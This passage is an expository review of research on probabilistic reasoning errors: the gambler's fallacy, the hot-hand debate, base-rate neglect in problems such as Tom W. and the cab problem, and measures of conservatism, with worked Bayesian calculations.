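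Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, tested whether knowing the odds affects people's predictions. In six experiments, participants saw sequences of eight results from a random device, a financial market or a person pursuing a goal, and predicted the next one. The researchers told them the exact rate of each outcome, told them it was one of three equally likely rates, or left it unknown. In most conditions, the longer a streak was, the more strongly people expected it to continue. They leaned towards a reversal only when the sequence came from a random device with a known rate of 50%.

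Rao and Hastie favour Rabin's explanation, but the results support it only in part. If a known rate were enough to produce the gambler's fallacy, people would have expected reversals from human performers and markets too. When the rate is unknown, expecting a streak to continue is reasonable, because by Bayes' rule each success is evidence of a higher rate. Evidence that people overreact to a streak must therefore show that they raise their estimates by more than the rule justifies.

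### A million sets of coin flips

In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked people about simulated flips of a fair coin. A computer generated a million sets of ten flips and a million sets of 1,000 flips. The researchers asked 104 customers of a food court in Pittsburgh, and later 308 students at Berkeley, what those sets contained. They also asked the students about a million sets of a million flips each. Because the computer had already produced the flips, every question had a definite answer, and the researchers could check whether a person's answers were consistent with each other. More accurate answers gave people a better chance of winning a cash prize, although the researchers admit that these incentives were weak.

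In one group of questions, the students and shoppers estimated how often a run of heads was followed by another head. The right answer is about 50% for a run of any length. For sets of ten, the students' average estimate was 45% after one head and 35% after nine. The shoppers' average fell from 46% to 32%. Some shoppers seem to have misunderstood the question, but without them the average still fell from 48% to 37%.

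These averages combine students who answered differently. Forty-four percent answered 50% every time, and the median answer was always 50%. Of the other 171 students, about two-thirds never went above 50%, and nobody consistently made the opposite error. The gambler's fallacy was therefore the most common mistake in the study, but most people did not make it.

The students who expected balance expected it even among flips that were not next to each other. When the researchers told them that five flips picked at random from a set of a thousand or a million were all heads, the students gave another random flip from that set only a 40% chance of heads, on average. Rabin's urn model cannot explain this, because its observer starts a new urn after every two draws. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the full pattern of answers does not fit any consistent theory of how the coin behaves.

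People also overestimated how often a short sequence is perfectly balanced. Ten coin flips give exactly five heads 25% of the time. When the options were fewer than five, exactly five and more than five heads, the average estimate for exactly five was 36% among the shoppers and 33% among the students. When people instead gave a figure for each number of heads from 0 to 10, the averages fell to 20% and 28%. People tend to spread their estimates too evenly over the categories they are given, so adding categories lowers the figure for each. This habit can make unequal chances look more alike, but it should not reverse their order. Yet the shoppers thought exactly five heads more likely than fewer than five (36% against about 32%), when it is less likely (25% against 38%).

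The effect of the categories also helps explain a puzzling result from 1972, when Israeli high-school students expected too much variation even among ten births. They had filled in eleven categories, several for very rare outcomes. Benjamin and colleagues tried five categories with more similar probabilities for ten coin flips: 0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 heads. The average estimates were then close to the truth, except that people somewhat overestimated the chance of exactly five heads.

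### Too little faith in large samples

Changing the categories did not remove the error for sets of a thousand flips. The number of heads is between 451 and 549 in 99.8% of these sets, but both groups estimated only about 40%, even with only three categories. In another version, the researchers divided the results into five categories, each with a probability of about 20%. People gave 26% to the lowest category (487 heads or fewer) and 27% to the highest (513 or more), but the correct figure for each was 21.5%. A habit of spreading estimates evenly cannot explain this, because the correct answers were already nearly even.

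Benjamin and colleagues call this error non-belief in the law of large numbers. People underestimate how closely a large sample will match the population. The evidence was less consistent for sets of a million coin flips. When people estimated probabilities for three equally likely categories, their average estimates were about right, which surprised the researchers, although individuals erred in both directions. With five categories, people again gave too much weight to the extreme ones.

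Belief in the law of small numbers is compatible with non-belief in the law of large numbers, because a person can underestimate the variation in small samples and overestimate it in large ones. For example, someone who ignored sample size and assumed a standard error of 10 percentage points for every sample would trust ten coin flips too much (the true figure is 15.8) and a thousand flips too little (1.6).

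In the experiments, though, people were roughly right about the spread of totals in ten flips, and their belief in the law of small numbers showed up mainly in what they expected after a streak. In his review, Benjamin treats the gambler's fallacy and non-belief in the law of large numbers as different kinds of error. He describes the first as a mistaken picture of how random processes work and the second as a failure to understand or apply a deep statistical principle.

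The two beliefs are inconsistent. If tails tended to follow heads, the share of heads in a thousand flips would be even closer to half than it is. People can hold both beliefs because they do not seem to work out the totals from what they believe about individual flips. Participants thought that after nine heads in a row, a tail was about twice as likely as another head. If so, nine heads in ten flips should be at least 20 times as likely as ten heads, because the one tail can fall on any of the ten flips. Their estimates of the totals implied that it was only about 10 times as likely, which is correct for a fair coin.

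People who doubt large samples will also be slow to accept what those samples show. In an experiment reported in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), people who had first stated what they expected drew the correct conclusion from large samples only 66% of the time. The researchers suggest two possible reasons, non-belief in the law of large numbers and reluctance to give up an earlier opinion.

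### The hot hand in basketball

Rabin's review includes a newspaper story about Bimbo Coles, a professional basketball player who had made only 37.9% of his shots in the 1997–98 season. The next season he made 15 of 26 shots over four games, and the newspaper called the turnaround "stunning". If his true rate had still been 37.9%, he would have had about a 3% chance of making at least 15 of any particular 26 shots, but Rabin calculates about a 76% chance of such a run at some point in a season of 348 shots. In the four games after the story, Coles made 7 of 21. He shot 45% over the rest of the season, so he may really have improved, but 26 shots were too few to show it.

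Basketball fans say that a player has a "hot hand" when they think that scoring several times in a row has made him more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky argued that this was an illusion. People expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so an ordinary streak looks to them like proof that the player is hot. *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes their controlled experiment, in which members of Cornell University's men's and women's teams each took 100 shots. The researchers compared how often players scored after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses, and found no significant evidence of a hot hand. For the next thirty years, most academics accepted that belief in the hot hand was a fallacy.

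Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this comparison was biased. An example with a fair coin shows why. Someone flips the coin three times and writes down each result that comes right after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
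| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences give a share of heads, and these shares average (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. The coin is still fair, since four of the eight results in the middle column are heads. The average is below half because each sequence counts equally, however many results it has. HHH has two results, both heads, but gets no more weight than HTT, which has a single tail.

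The bias is generally smaller in longer sequences and larger after longer streaks. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%. A player with a constant 50% chance of scoring will therefore tend to show a scoring rate below 50% after a streak of hits and above 50% after a streak of misses. If his rate is the same after both, that is some evidence of a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, they found significant evidence of streak shooting in the Cornell data, with large effects. They report that the conclusions of two later replications also reverse.

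The bias is hard to spot, even for people who know statistics well. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a lottery ticket that depends on four flips of a fair coin. It pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If the share is exactly half, or no flip follows a head, the seller flips the coin four more times. The ticket is worth $4, not the $5 it seems to be worth, because only four of the ten sequences that settle the bet win. The same bias may help the gambler's fallacy persist. Someone who watches many short sequences and weights them equally will find that heads follow heads less than half the time.

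Researchers still don't know how common the hot hand is. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the Cornell data and found clear evidence against randomness for only one of the 26 players. That player, Shooter 109, made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. The 1985 article noted his result but said that one significant result among 26 could be luck. Ritzwoller and Romano show that his result remains significant after correcting for the number of players. They also calculate that the Cornell experiment and three others like it were too small to detect a hot hand of realistic size, so the lack of evidence for the other 25 players is only weak evidence that they didn't have one. The 1985 researchers had concluded from a small sample that an effect did not exist, although one of them, Tversky, had warned psychologists in 1971 about the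 low power of small studies.

Data from real games suggest a small hot-hand effect. Arkes (2010) studied a full NBA season of free throws, which are unguarded and often taken in pairs. Better shooters are more likely to make both, so simply comparing second throws after makes and misses would exaggerate the effect. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) reports that Arkes found making the first throw raised the chance of making the second by 2 to 3 percentage points.

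The claim that belief in the hot hand is simply an illusion no longer holds. Fans may still overestimate the hot hand, a possibility Miller and Sanjurjo accept. Ritzwoller and Romano find that nobody has yet measured fans' beliefs in a way that can be compared directly with players' shooting. They call for much larger sets of shots and more precise questions about what fans expect.

Belief in the law of small numbers was part of the explanation for the supposed illusion, but the evidence that people hold this belief does not depend on basketball. The bias that Miller and Sanjurjo discovered arises when researchers calculate what follows a streak in recorded data, so it does not affect the findings that lottery players avoid numbers that have just won and that students give heads a 35% chance after nine heads in a row.

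## Do people ignore base rates?

In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned that clinicians who use imperfect tests to predict rare outcomes, such as suicide, will often be wrong if they overlook how rare those outcomes are. They drew their examples from published work on diagnosis and did no experiments. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, reported the first controlled experiments, and many others followed. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, use base-rate neglect to mean either ignoring a base rate or giving it far too little weight. Some experiments support only the second, weaker claim.

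### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky described an imaginary graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent but not very creative, fond of order and neat systems, and with little sympathy for other people. His writing is dull apart from some corny puns and occasional science-fiction ideas.

Three groups each answered a different question. The first group, 69 people, did not see the sketch and guessed what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. The second group, 65 people, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, in which people interpret inkblots or other ambiguous material.

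| Field | Estimated share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
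| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

(A rank of 1 is the most similar or the most likely.)

The last two columns are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between judged likelihood and estimated base rate was −0.65. The similarity ranks have almost the same correlation with the base rates, about −0.6, because Tom resembles students in some of the smaller fields. The negative correlation for likelihood therefore doesn't mean that the psychology students preferred fields for being small. If they had given the base rates some weight, they would have ranked the largest fields higher for likelihood than for similarity. But they ranked humanities and education, the largest of all, slightly lower.

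More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the first group thought humanities and education had nearly three times as many students. By Bayes' rule, their ranking would still be right if the sketch fitted computer science students more than 2.9 times as often as humanities and education students. Nobody knows whether it does, so their ranking can't be checked against a correct answer.

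Kahneman and Tversky's case therefore depends on what the students thought of the evidence. When asked how often predictions from projective tests would pick the right field, they gave a median estimate of 23%. By the first group's estimates, someone who always answered "humanities and education" without reading the sketches would be right 20% of the time. People who think a test adds so little should rank the fields largely by size, but as far as the averages can show, these students ignored size altogether.

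In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky varied how accurate they said people's predictions would be. They used five sketches of ninth-grade boys, which a counselor had supposedly written after an interview, and asked people which field each boy had entered as a graduate student. They told 55 people that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and 50 others that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group should have relied more on the base rates, but the average correlation between a person's rankings of the fields and the base rates was 0.16, compared with 0.13 in the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lower accuracy did reduce people's confidence, but the second group still gave their own first choices a 56% chance of being right, on average, just after being told that such predictions were right about 27% of the time.

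Both groups then ranked the fields for a student called Don. They knew only that he had been in the original study and was now a first-year graduate student. This time, the average rankings correlated 0.74 with the base rates. People evidently had a fair idea of which fields were large and could use it, but they didn't when they had a sketch to read.

Experienced judges made a similar mistake when they had to predict a number. Here the population average serves as the base rate, and weak evidence should move a prediction only slightly from it. In over 200 cases, officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of successful candidates at officer school. They knew from research that the correlation between their predictions and the actual results was only about 0.2 to 0.4. With evidence that weak, the best predictions are only 20% to 40% as spread out as the actual grades.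 Yet the officers' predictions were as spread out as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

### Engineers and lawyers

The psychology students had to supply the base rates for Tom W. from memory, and nobody could calculate the right answer. Kahneman and Tversky removed both difficulties in their next experiment. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Each participant read five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants could earn a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

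One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who takes no interest in politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. He sounds like an engineer, but nobody can say exactly how many times more often such a description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky did not need to know, because they could compare the two groups. If we call the unknown likelihood ratio R, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 30/70 × R in the first group and 70/30 × R in the second. Dividing the second by the first removes R:

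(70/30 × R) ÷ (30/70 × R) = (7/3)² = 5.44

The second group's odds should therefore be 5.44 times the first group's, however informative the description is. A description that fits engineers and lawyers equally well (R = 1) should give probabilities of 30% and 70%. One that fits engineers four times as often as lawyers should give 63% and 90%.

The average answer over the five descriptions was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. In odds, that is a rise from 1 to about 1.2, when the odds should have risen to 5.44, a probability of 84%. This comparison is approximate because the averages combine different descriptions. The five-point difference was statistically significant, so the participants as a whole used the base rate, but they gave it a small fraction of the weight it deserved.

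For some descriptions, the base rate had no visible effect on people's answers. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1977) describes John, an argumentative man who is active in local politics and collects rare books. The median estimate of the probability that he was a lawyer was 95% both in the group where 70 of the 100 men were lawyers and in the group where only 30 were. If 95% was right for the first group, the second group's estimate should have been about 78%.

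The most surprising answers were about Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who is able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to reveal nothing about his profession. The participants agreed that it revealed nothing, but their median probability was 50% in both groups, when it should have been 30% in one and 70% in the other. The last question on the form was about a man picked at random, with no description, and the median answers were exactly 30% and 70%. The worthless description had made people ignore a base rate that they otherwise used correctly.

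Other researchers did not always get this result. In their 1981 report, Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that, under apparently similar conditions, Ginosar and Trope had found that people relied entirely on the base rate. In most studies, an uninformative description weakened the effect of the base rate but did not remove it. Critics have also questioned whether participants believed that the descriptions were selected at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank thought the main question had become when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do.

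### The cab problem

Kahneman and Tversky at first attributed these answers to representativeness, because John, like Steve the supposed librarian, fits the stereotype equally well whatever the base rate. But people also neglect base rates in problems that involve no stereotype, such as one about a traffic accident.

A city has two cab companies. Green owns 85% of the cabs and Blue owns 15%. One night a cab is involved in a hit-and-run, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

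Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs he calls Blue are Blue, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 41%, and it was probably Green despite what he said. In odds, 15:85 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives 12:17.

Several hundred people have answered versions of this problem, and both the median and the most common answer are usually 80%. When the researchers left out the witness, almost everyone gave the base rate, 15%. Bar-Hillel reports that the usual answer stayed the same after many changes to the problem, such as presenting the witness before the base rate, swapping the colours and replacing the percentages with words such as "most". Most participants in her own experiments answered the questions as part of their entrance exams for the Hebrew University, so they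 presumably tried hard. In her version of the cab problem, 36% of people answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer near 41%.

She thinks people answer 80% because of a tempting argument that a witness who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance of being right on this occasion. The argument ignores what he said on this occasion, and his accuracy depends on which color he names. If he saw all 100 cabs, he would call 71 of them Green and be right about 68 of those, or 96%. He would be right about only 41% of the cabs he called Blue. His overall accuracy of 80% combines these two rates.

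People also had trouble predicting what the witness would say. Tversky and Kahneman told another group that the witness had named a colour, without saying which, and asked how likely he was to have said Blue. The correct answer is 29%, because the witness would call 29 cabs in 100 Blue. The median answer was 15%, which is the base rate with no allowance for the witness's mistakes.

### Base rates with a causal meaning

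Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence of the cab problem. In the new version, the two companies are about the same size, but 85% of the city's cab accidents involve Green cabs and 15% involve Blue ones. The calculation is the same, and the answer is still 41%. The table compares two groups' answers.

| Answer | 85% of cabs are Green (69 people) | 85% of accidents involve Green cabs (72 people) |
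|---|---|---|
| 80%, the witness's accuracy | 45% | 18% |
| 15%, the base rate | 7% | 18% |
| Between the two | 35% | 60% |
| Other | 13% | 4% |

The median answer to the new version was 55%, though Tversky and Kahneman give 60% in their later report. Both figures are well above 41%, so people as a group still underweighted the base rate, but most no longer ignored it. Not everyone ignored it even in the original version. The median there was 80%, but the first column shows that about a third of the answers lay between 15% and 80%.

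Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by arguing that the accident figures suggest a cause. If Green cabs have most of the accidents although the fleets are equal in size, Green drivers are probably careless, which makes any particular Green cab a more likely culprit. Fleet size is not evidence of how anyone drives. They call base rates like the accident figures causal and those like fleet size incidental, and they argue that people use causal base rates but often disregard incidental ones.

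They found the same contrast in two problems about deaths by suicide, both with a correct answer of 43%. In the first, 80% of young adults are married and 20% are single, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. They asked how likely it was that a young adult who died by suicide was single. The median answer was 75%, which would be right if there were as many single people as married ones. In the second, girls make 80% of suicide attempts among adolescents, but boys' attempts are three times as likely to be fatal. They asked how likely it was that an adolescent who died by suicide was a boy, and the median answer was 50%. A tendency to attempt suicide seems more relevant to a death than the number of married people does.

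The psychologist Icek Ajzen tested the distinction in 1977. Participants read short descriptions of students and judged how likely each was to have passed an exam at Yale. Their estimates were 34 percentage points higher, on average, when they read that 75% of the class had passed than when they read that 75% had failed. Other participants read that a psychologist had deliberately interviewed mostly students who had passed, or mostly students who had failed, so the 75% was not evidence of how difficult the exam was. For them, the difference was only 12 points. Tversky and Kahneman think the two base rates should have had roughly the same effect. That is true if the student was one of those the psychologist interviewed, but participants who did not assume this had good reason to give the second base rate less weight.

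Even a causal base rate may get much less weight than it should. Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of 53 people how likely David, an industrious student with little intellectual curiosity, was to have won a scholarship at his school. The median answer was 25% when 5% of the students had won one and 50% when 40% had. Tversky and Kahneman present this as a case where people are sensitive to the base rate, and the participants clearly were. But as with the engineers and lawyers, the effect of the description cancels out when the two groups' odds are compared, so changing the base rate from 5% to 40% should multiply the odds by 12.7. Judging by the median answers, the participants multiplied them by only 3.

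### Bar-Hillel's account of relevance

Bar-Hillel's broader explanation is that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem and let the more relevant ones dominate. They combine two pieces only if both seem equally relevant. Information can seem more relevant because of a causal connection or because it is more specific to the case in question. A witness's report seems more specific than the sizes of the cab fleets because it is about the cab the witness saw rather than cabs in general.

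If this is right, people should use an incidental base rate when the other evidence is equally general. Bar-Hillel tested this by replacing the witness with a pedestrian who could not see the cab's colour but heard an intercom inside it. In this version, 80% of the smaller company's cabs have intercoms, compared with 20% of the larger company's. The correct answer is still 41%, and the median answer from 35 people was 48%. A theory based on causes alone would not predict this, because neither the intercoms nor the fleet sizes explain the accident.

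In another problem, she made the base rate more specific. A pumping station has two motors of the same model, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to motor B. The median probability that B was the cause was 40%, almost exactly right, but the answers varied so widely that this does not mean most people worked out the correct answer. Bar-Hillel used seven problems of these two kinds, all with the same numbers, and their medians ranged from 38% to 75%. The most common answer overall was still 80%. Making the two pieces of information seem equally relevant helped, but much less reliably than the two best-known examples suggest.

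Bar-Hillel also tested whether people simply find it too hard to combine two uncertain pieces of information. She gave 27 people a cab problem with two witnesses who disagreed. One, who was right 80% of the time, said the cab belonged to the smaller company, and the other, who was right 70% of the time, said it belonged to the larger one. Just over half of the participants answered 55%, the average of the 80% and 30% that the two statements seem to imply. When both witnesses named the smaller company, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, again the average, although a second witness who agrees with the first should make us more confident than the first alone. If the witnesses are independent, the correct answers are about 23% and 62%. The participants could combine two sources of information, though badly, but they still ignored the sizes of the companies.

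Bar-Hillel never asked her participants how relevant they found each piece of information, which weakens this account. She inferred relevance partly from her own intuition and says she has no theory of what determines it. Without a separate measure, researchers can easily explain any result afterwards by saying that people must have found the base rate relevant or irrelevant. The best direct evidence comes from a 1976 study in which Lyon and Slovic asked people whether the base rate, the witness or both mattered in the cab problem, and gave a reasoned argument for each option. Half the participants chose the witness alone, even though they had just read the correct argument for using both.

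### Doctors and a rare disease

A doctor interpreting a test result faces the same kind of problem as the court. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked a question of 60 people at Harvard Medical School: 20 fourth-year students, 20 house officers (doctors in hospital training) and 20 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. If a person tests positive, and the doctor knows nothing about any symptoms, what is the chance that the person has the disease?

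Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the other 999 will test positive anyway. If the test detects every true case, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The question does not give the test's sensitivity, but a less sensitive test would only lower this chance.

Tversky and Kahneman report that only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer. Almost half answered 95%, so the base rate had no apparent effect on them. The average answer was 56%, which means the remaining 22 or so averaged about 35%. Some of them may have realised that the disease was rare but given that fact too little weight.

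An answer of 95% may also come from misunderstanding the term "false-positive rate". Someone who thinks a rate of 5% means that 5% of positive results are false would conclude that 95% are true, without needing the prevalence. We cannot tell from one question whether the participants misread the term or understood it and disregarded the prevalence. The experiment does show that medical training was not enough to prevent the error, although it involved only 60 people at a single medical school.

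Other people make the opposite mistake and ignore the new evidence. Johnson and Tubau point out that participants often give the base rate itself as their answer, and that the typical error depends on how the researchers phrase the question. A doctor who gave the base rate would say that a patient with a positive result has a 0.1% chance of being ill.

### Differences between people

Most experiments on base rates resemble the question about the rare disease, with a very low base rate and an accurate test. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, doubted that results from such a narrow range of problems would apply to others. They tested a much wider range of base rates, hit rates (another name for sensitivity) and false-alarm rates, and analysed each participant's answers separately.

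The usual base-rate neglect appeared in this wider range too, but the participants fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it. Different mathematical models fitted the two groups best, which suggests that they were reasoning in different ways and not just giving the base rate different weights.

The older averages can hide differences between people. In the engineer-lawyer study, the two groups' averages differed by five percentage points. That difference could arise if everyone gave the base rate a little weight, or if seven people in eight ignored it and the eighth used it perfectly. For a description that reveals nothing, such as Dick's, the eighth person would answer 30% in one group and 70% in the other, so the averages would differ by 40/8, or five points. The medians would not differ at all, because they would reflect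 only the majority. An average or a median for the whole group cannot distinguish these possibilities, so "people underweight base rates" may be true of a group even if few of its members do exactly that.

Other groups of participants may not divide the way Stengard and colleagues' did. In the cab problem, few people came near the correct answer, so few seem to have used the base rate fully. Differences in procedure may partly explain this. Modelling each person separately requires several answers from each, whereas many older experiments asked each person one question or kept the base rate the same throughout. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that base rates have more influence when the same person sees several different ones. This does not always reflect better reasoning, because people tend to give more weight to anything that varies from question to question, even if it is irrelevant.

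To check whether the original results hold up, Chan and Feldman have proposed repeating seven of the 1973 studies, including those on Tom W. and on engineers and lawyers, with about 800 online participants. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, accepted the plan in principle in May 2024. Chan and Feldman do not appear to have published any results yet. The plan includes simulated data for testing the analysis, which are not evidence about how people reason.

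Each participant will take part in all seven studies, and one reviewer worried that people might learn from the earlier ones and answer the later ones differently. The same reviewer pointed out that many people on Prolific, the recruitment site, have a lot of practice at taking studies. In one of his own samples, the median participant had already completed more than 1,700. Another reviewer suggested checking for learning during the experiment by separately analysing each person's answers to the first study they see.

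## Why do people underweight base rates and sample size?

Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance. Neither the base rate nor the sample size affects how closely a case resembles a category or a sample resembles the process that produced it, so people who judge by resemblance ignore both.

Kahneman and Tversky defined representativeness in two parts in 1972. People judge a sample probable if it matches the population in its essential features, such as the share of heads, and reflects the obvious features of the process that produced it, such as the irregularity of coin flips. The second part explains why people judge HTHTHTHT less likely than a less regular sequence with four heads, although all sequences of eight flips are equally likely.

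Resemblance can even lead people to break a basic rule of probability. Benjamin describes a 1983 study in which Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely, but 85% chose it. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. But a majority still made the error when the first option explicitly included feminists.

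### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick later made representativeness part of a broader theory called attribute substitution. When a question is hard, people answer an easier one in its place. Asked how likely Steve is to be a librarian, for example, they judge how much he sounds like one. Kahneman and Frederick think people have two ways of answering statistical questions, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and governed by rules. Most of the mathematical psychologists in the 1969 survey could have worked out the right answers with a short calculation, but they guessed.

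If people answer questions about probability by judging resemblance, their judgments of the two should match. Ranking common categories higher for likelihood than for similarity would count against this theory. People did not do this when they ranked the likely fields of Tom W., a graduate student, and their ranking followed resemblance almost exactly.

The cab problem is harder for the theory to explain, because a cab does not resemble a stereotype. Defenders could reply that people answer a different easy question there, such as how reliable the witness is, but if any easy question will do, the theory can accommodate almost any wrong answer. To test it, researchers have to name the easier question in advance and measure people's answers to it separately, as Kahneman and Tversky did for Tom W. Also, if people completely replaced the original question with an easier one, the base rate would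 have no effect on their answers, but in most experiments it has some.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1996 that representativeness was so vague that researchers could fit it to almost any result afterwards. Kahneman and Tversky had anticipated this objection in 1972. They wrote that resemblance is easier to judge than to define, and that they had used only cases where people agree about which of two things is more representative. That is a fair defence of their experiments, but it gives no way to predict people's answers when they disagree about what is representative or when nothing in the problem resembles anything else.

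### Measuring the two errors separately

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a formula that measures how much weight people give to each kind of information:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

When a and b are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1. If a is 0, the person ignores the base rate completely, because any odds raised to the power of 0 equal 1. Conservatism means that b is below 1, so the person's belief moves less than the evidence warrants. The formula describes people's answers but doesn't explain why they give them.

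In the cab problem, the prior odds are 15:85 and the likelihood ratio is 4. If people give the witness the right weight (b = 1), their answer depends on a as follows.

| a | Probability that the cab was Blue |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 41% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0 | 80% |

Researchers can't work out both exponents from one answer. A person who says 80% may have ignored the base rate, but someone who used it fully and greatly overrated the witness (a = 1, b = 2.25) would give the same answer. Researchers can isolate b by making the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, since prior odds of 1 stay at 1 whatever the exponent. They can isolate a by using evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well.

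Psychologists discovered conservatism first. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues studied it with urns of coloured poker chips. In one of Edwards's examples, one urn has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that it is the mostly red urn, but the right answer is 97%. Their answers imply a b of about 0.25 to 0.4.

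Tversky had trained with Edwards, and he lectured on conservatism to Kahneman's graduate class in 1968–69. Kahneman was sceptical, partly because people often seem to jump to conclusions. The two met for lunch to discuss it and began collaborating.

A person can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect, though the two sound like opposites. In the cab problem, someone with a and b both equal to 0.5 would answer 46%, which is nearly right because the two errors nearly cancel. Benjamin finds in his review that people typically make both. The table gives his average estimates, mostly from experiments with urns.

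| How people received the evidence | b (evidence) | a (base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All at once, in experiments that paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One piece at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The estimates for evidence given all at once come from 16 papers, while those for evidence given piece by piece come from a smaller set and vary widely. Paying people for accuracy raised b, the exponent on the evidence, but not a, the exponent on the base rate. The exponents also depend on the problem. When people saw a single draw, the average b was 0.70. Combining this with an a of 0.60 gives 48% for the cab problem, far below people's usual answer of 80%. So the weights people use in problems about chips and urns do not carry over to a story about a witness.

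When a, the weight people give the base rate, is low, evidence for a likely hypothesis can make them less confident in it. In a 1992 experiment by Tversky and Dale Griffin, people learned that a hypothesis had a 90% chance of being true. They then saw ten draws, each with a 60% chance of favouring the hypothesis if it was true and a 40% chance if it was false. When seven of the ten draws favoured the hypothesis, the median answer fell to 85%, although it should have risen to 98%. When the draws split five to five, which is no evidence either way, the median answer fell to 60%, which implies an a of only 0.18.

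People can give less weight to what they already know after receiving evidence that tells them nothing. In 1977 Troutman and Shanteau had people judge which of two boxes some beads came from. After two informative beads, people gave one of the boxes a 69.9% chance on average, when the right answer was 84%. The experimenter then drew no beads and asked for a new estimate, and the average fell to 66.9%. This suggests that people start to discount a base rate when they try to update it. It also fits the finding that people use the base rate correctly when they know nothing else about a man, but ignore it once they have read a worthless description of him.

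### Why larger samples count for too little

Neglect of sample size shows up in the other exponent, b. The table gives the b implied by people's answers to three versions of the 1972 two-deck card problem, all with the same share of Xs among the drawn cards.

| Cards drawn | Correct probability | Median answer | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 X, 4 O | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
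| 40 X, 20 O | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

People gave almost the same answer each time, so b fell as the evidence grew. Representativeness predicts this, because all three samples resemble the deck equally well. The idea that people apply Bayes' rule to mistaken beliefs about samples predicts it too. Someone who thinks the share of Xs varies as much across samples of sixty cards as across samples of six will not think sixty cards give much stronger evidence.

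Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards tested this second explanation in 1968. They asked 24 undergraduates to judge which of two populations various samples had come from, and then to estimate how often each possible sample would occur. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule to these estimates, the results were very close to the students' judgments about the populations. Wheeler and Beach found a similar match that year with 17 participants. Both experiments were very small, but they tested the explanation directly, and they suggest that some conservatism is sound reasoning from false beliefs about chance.

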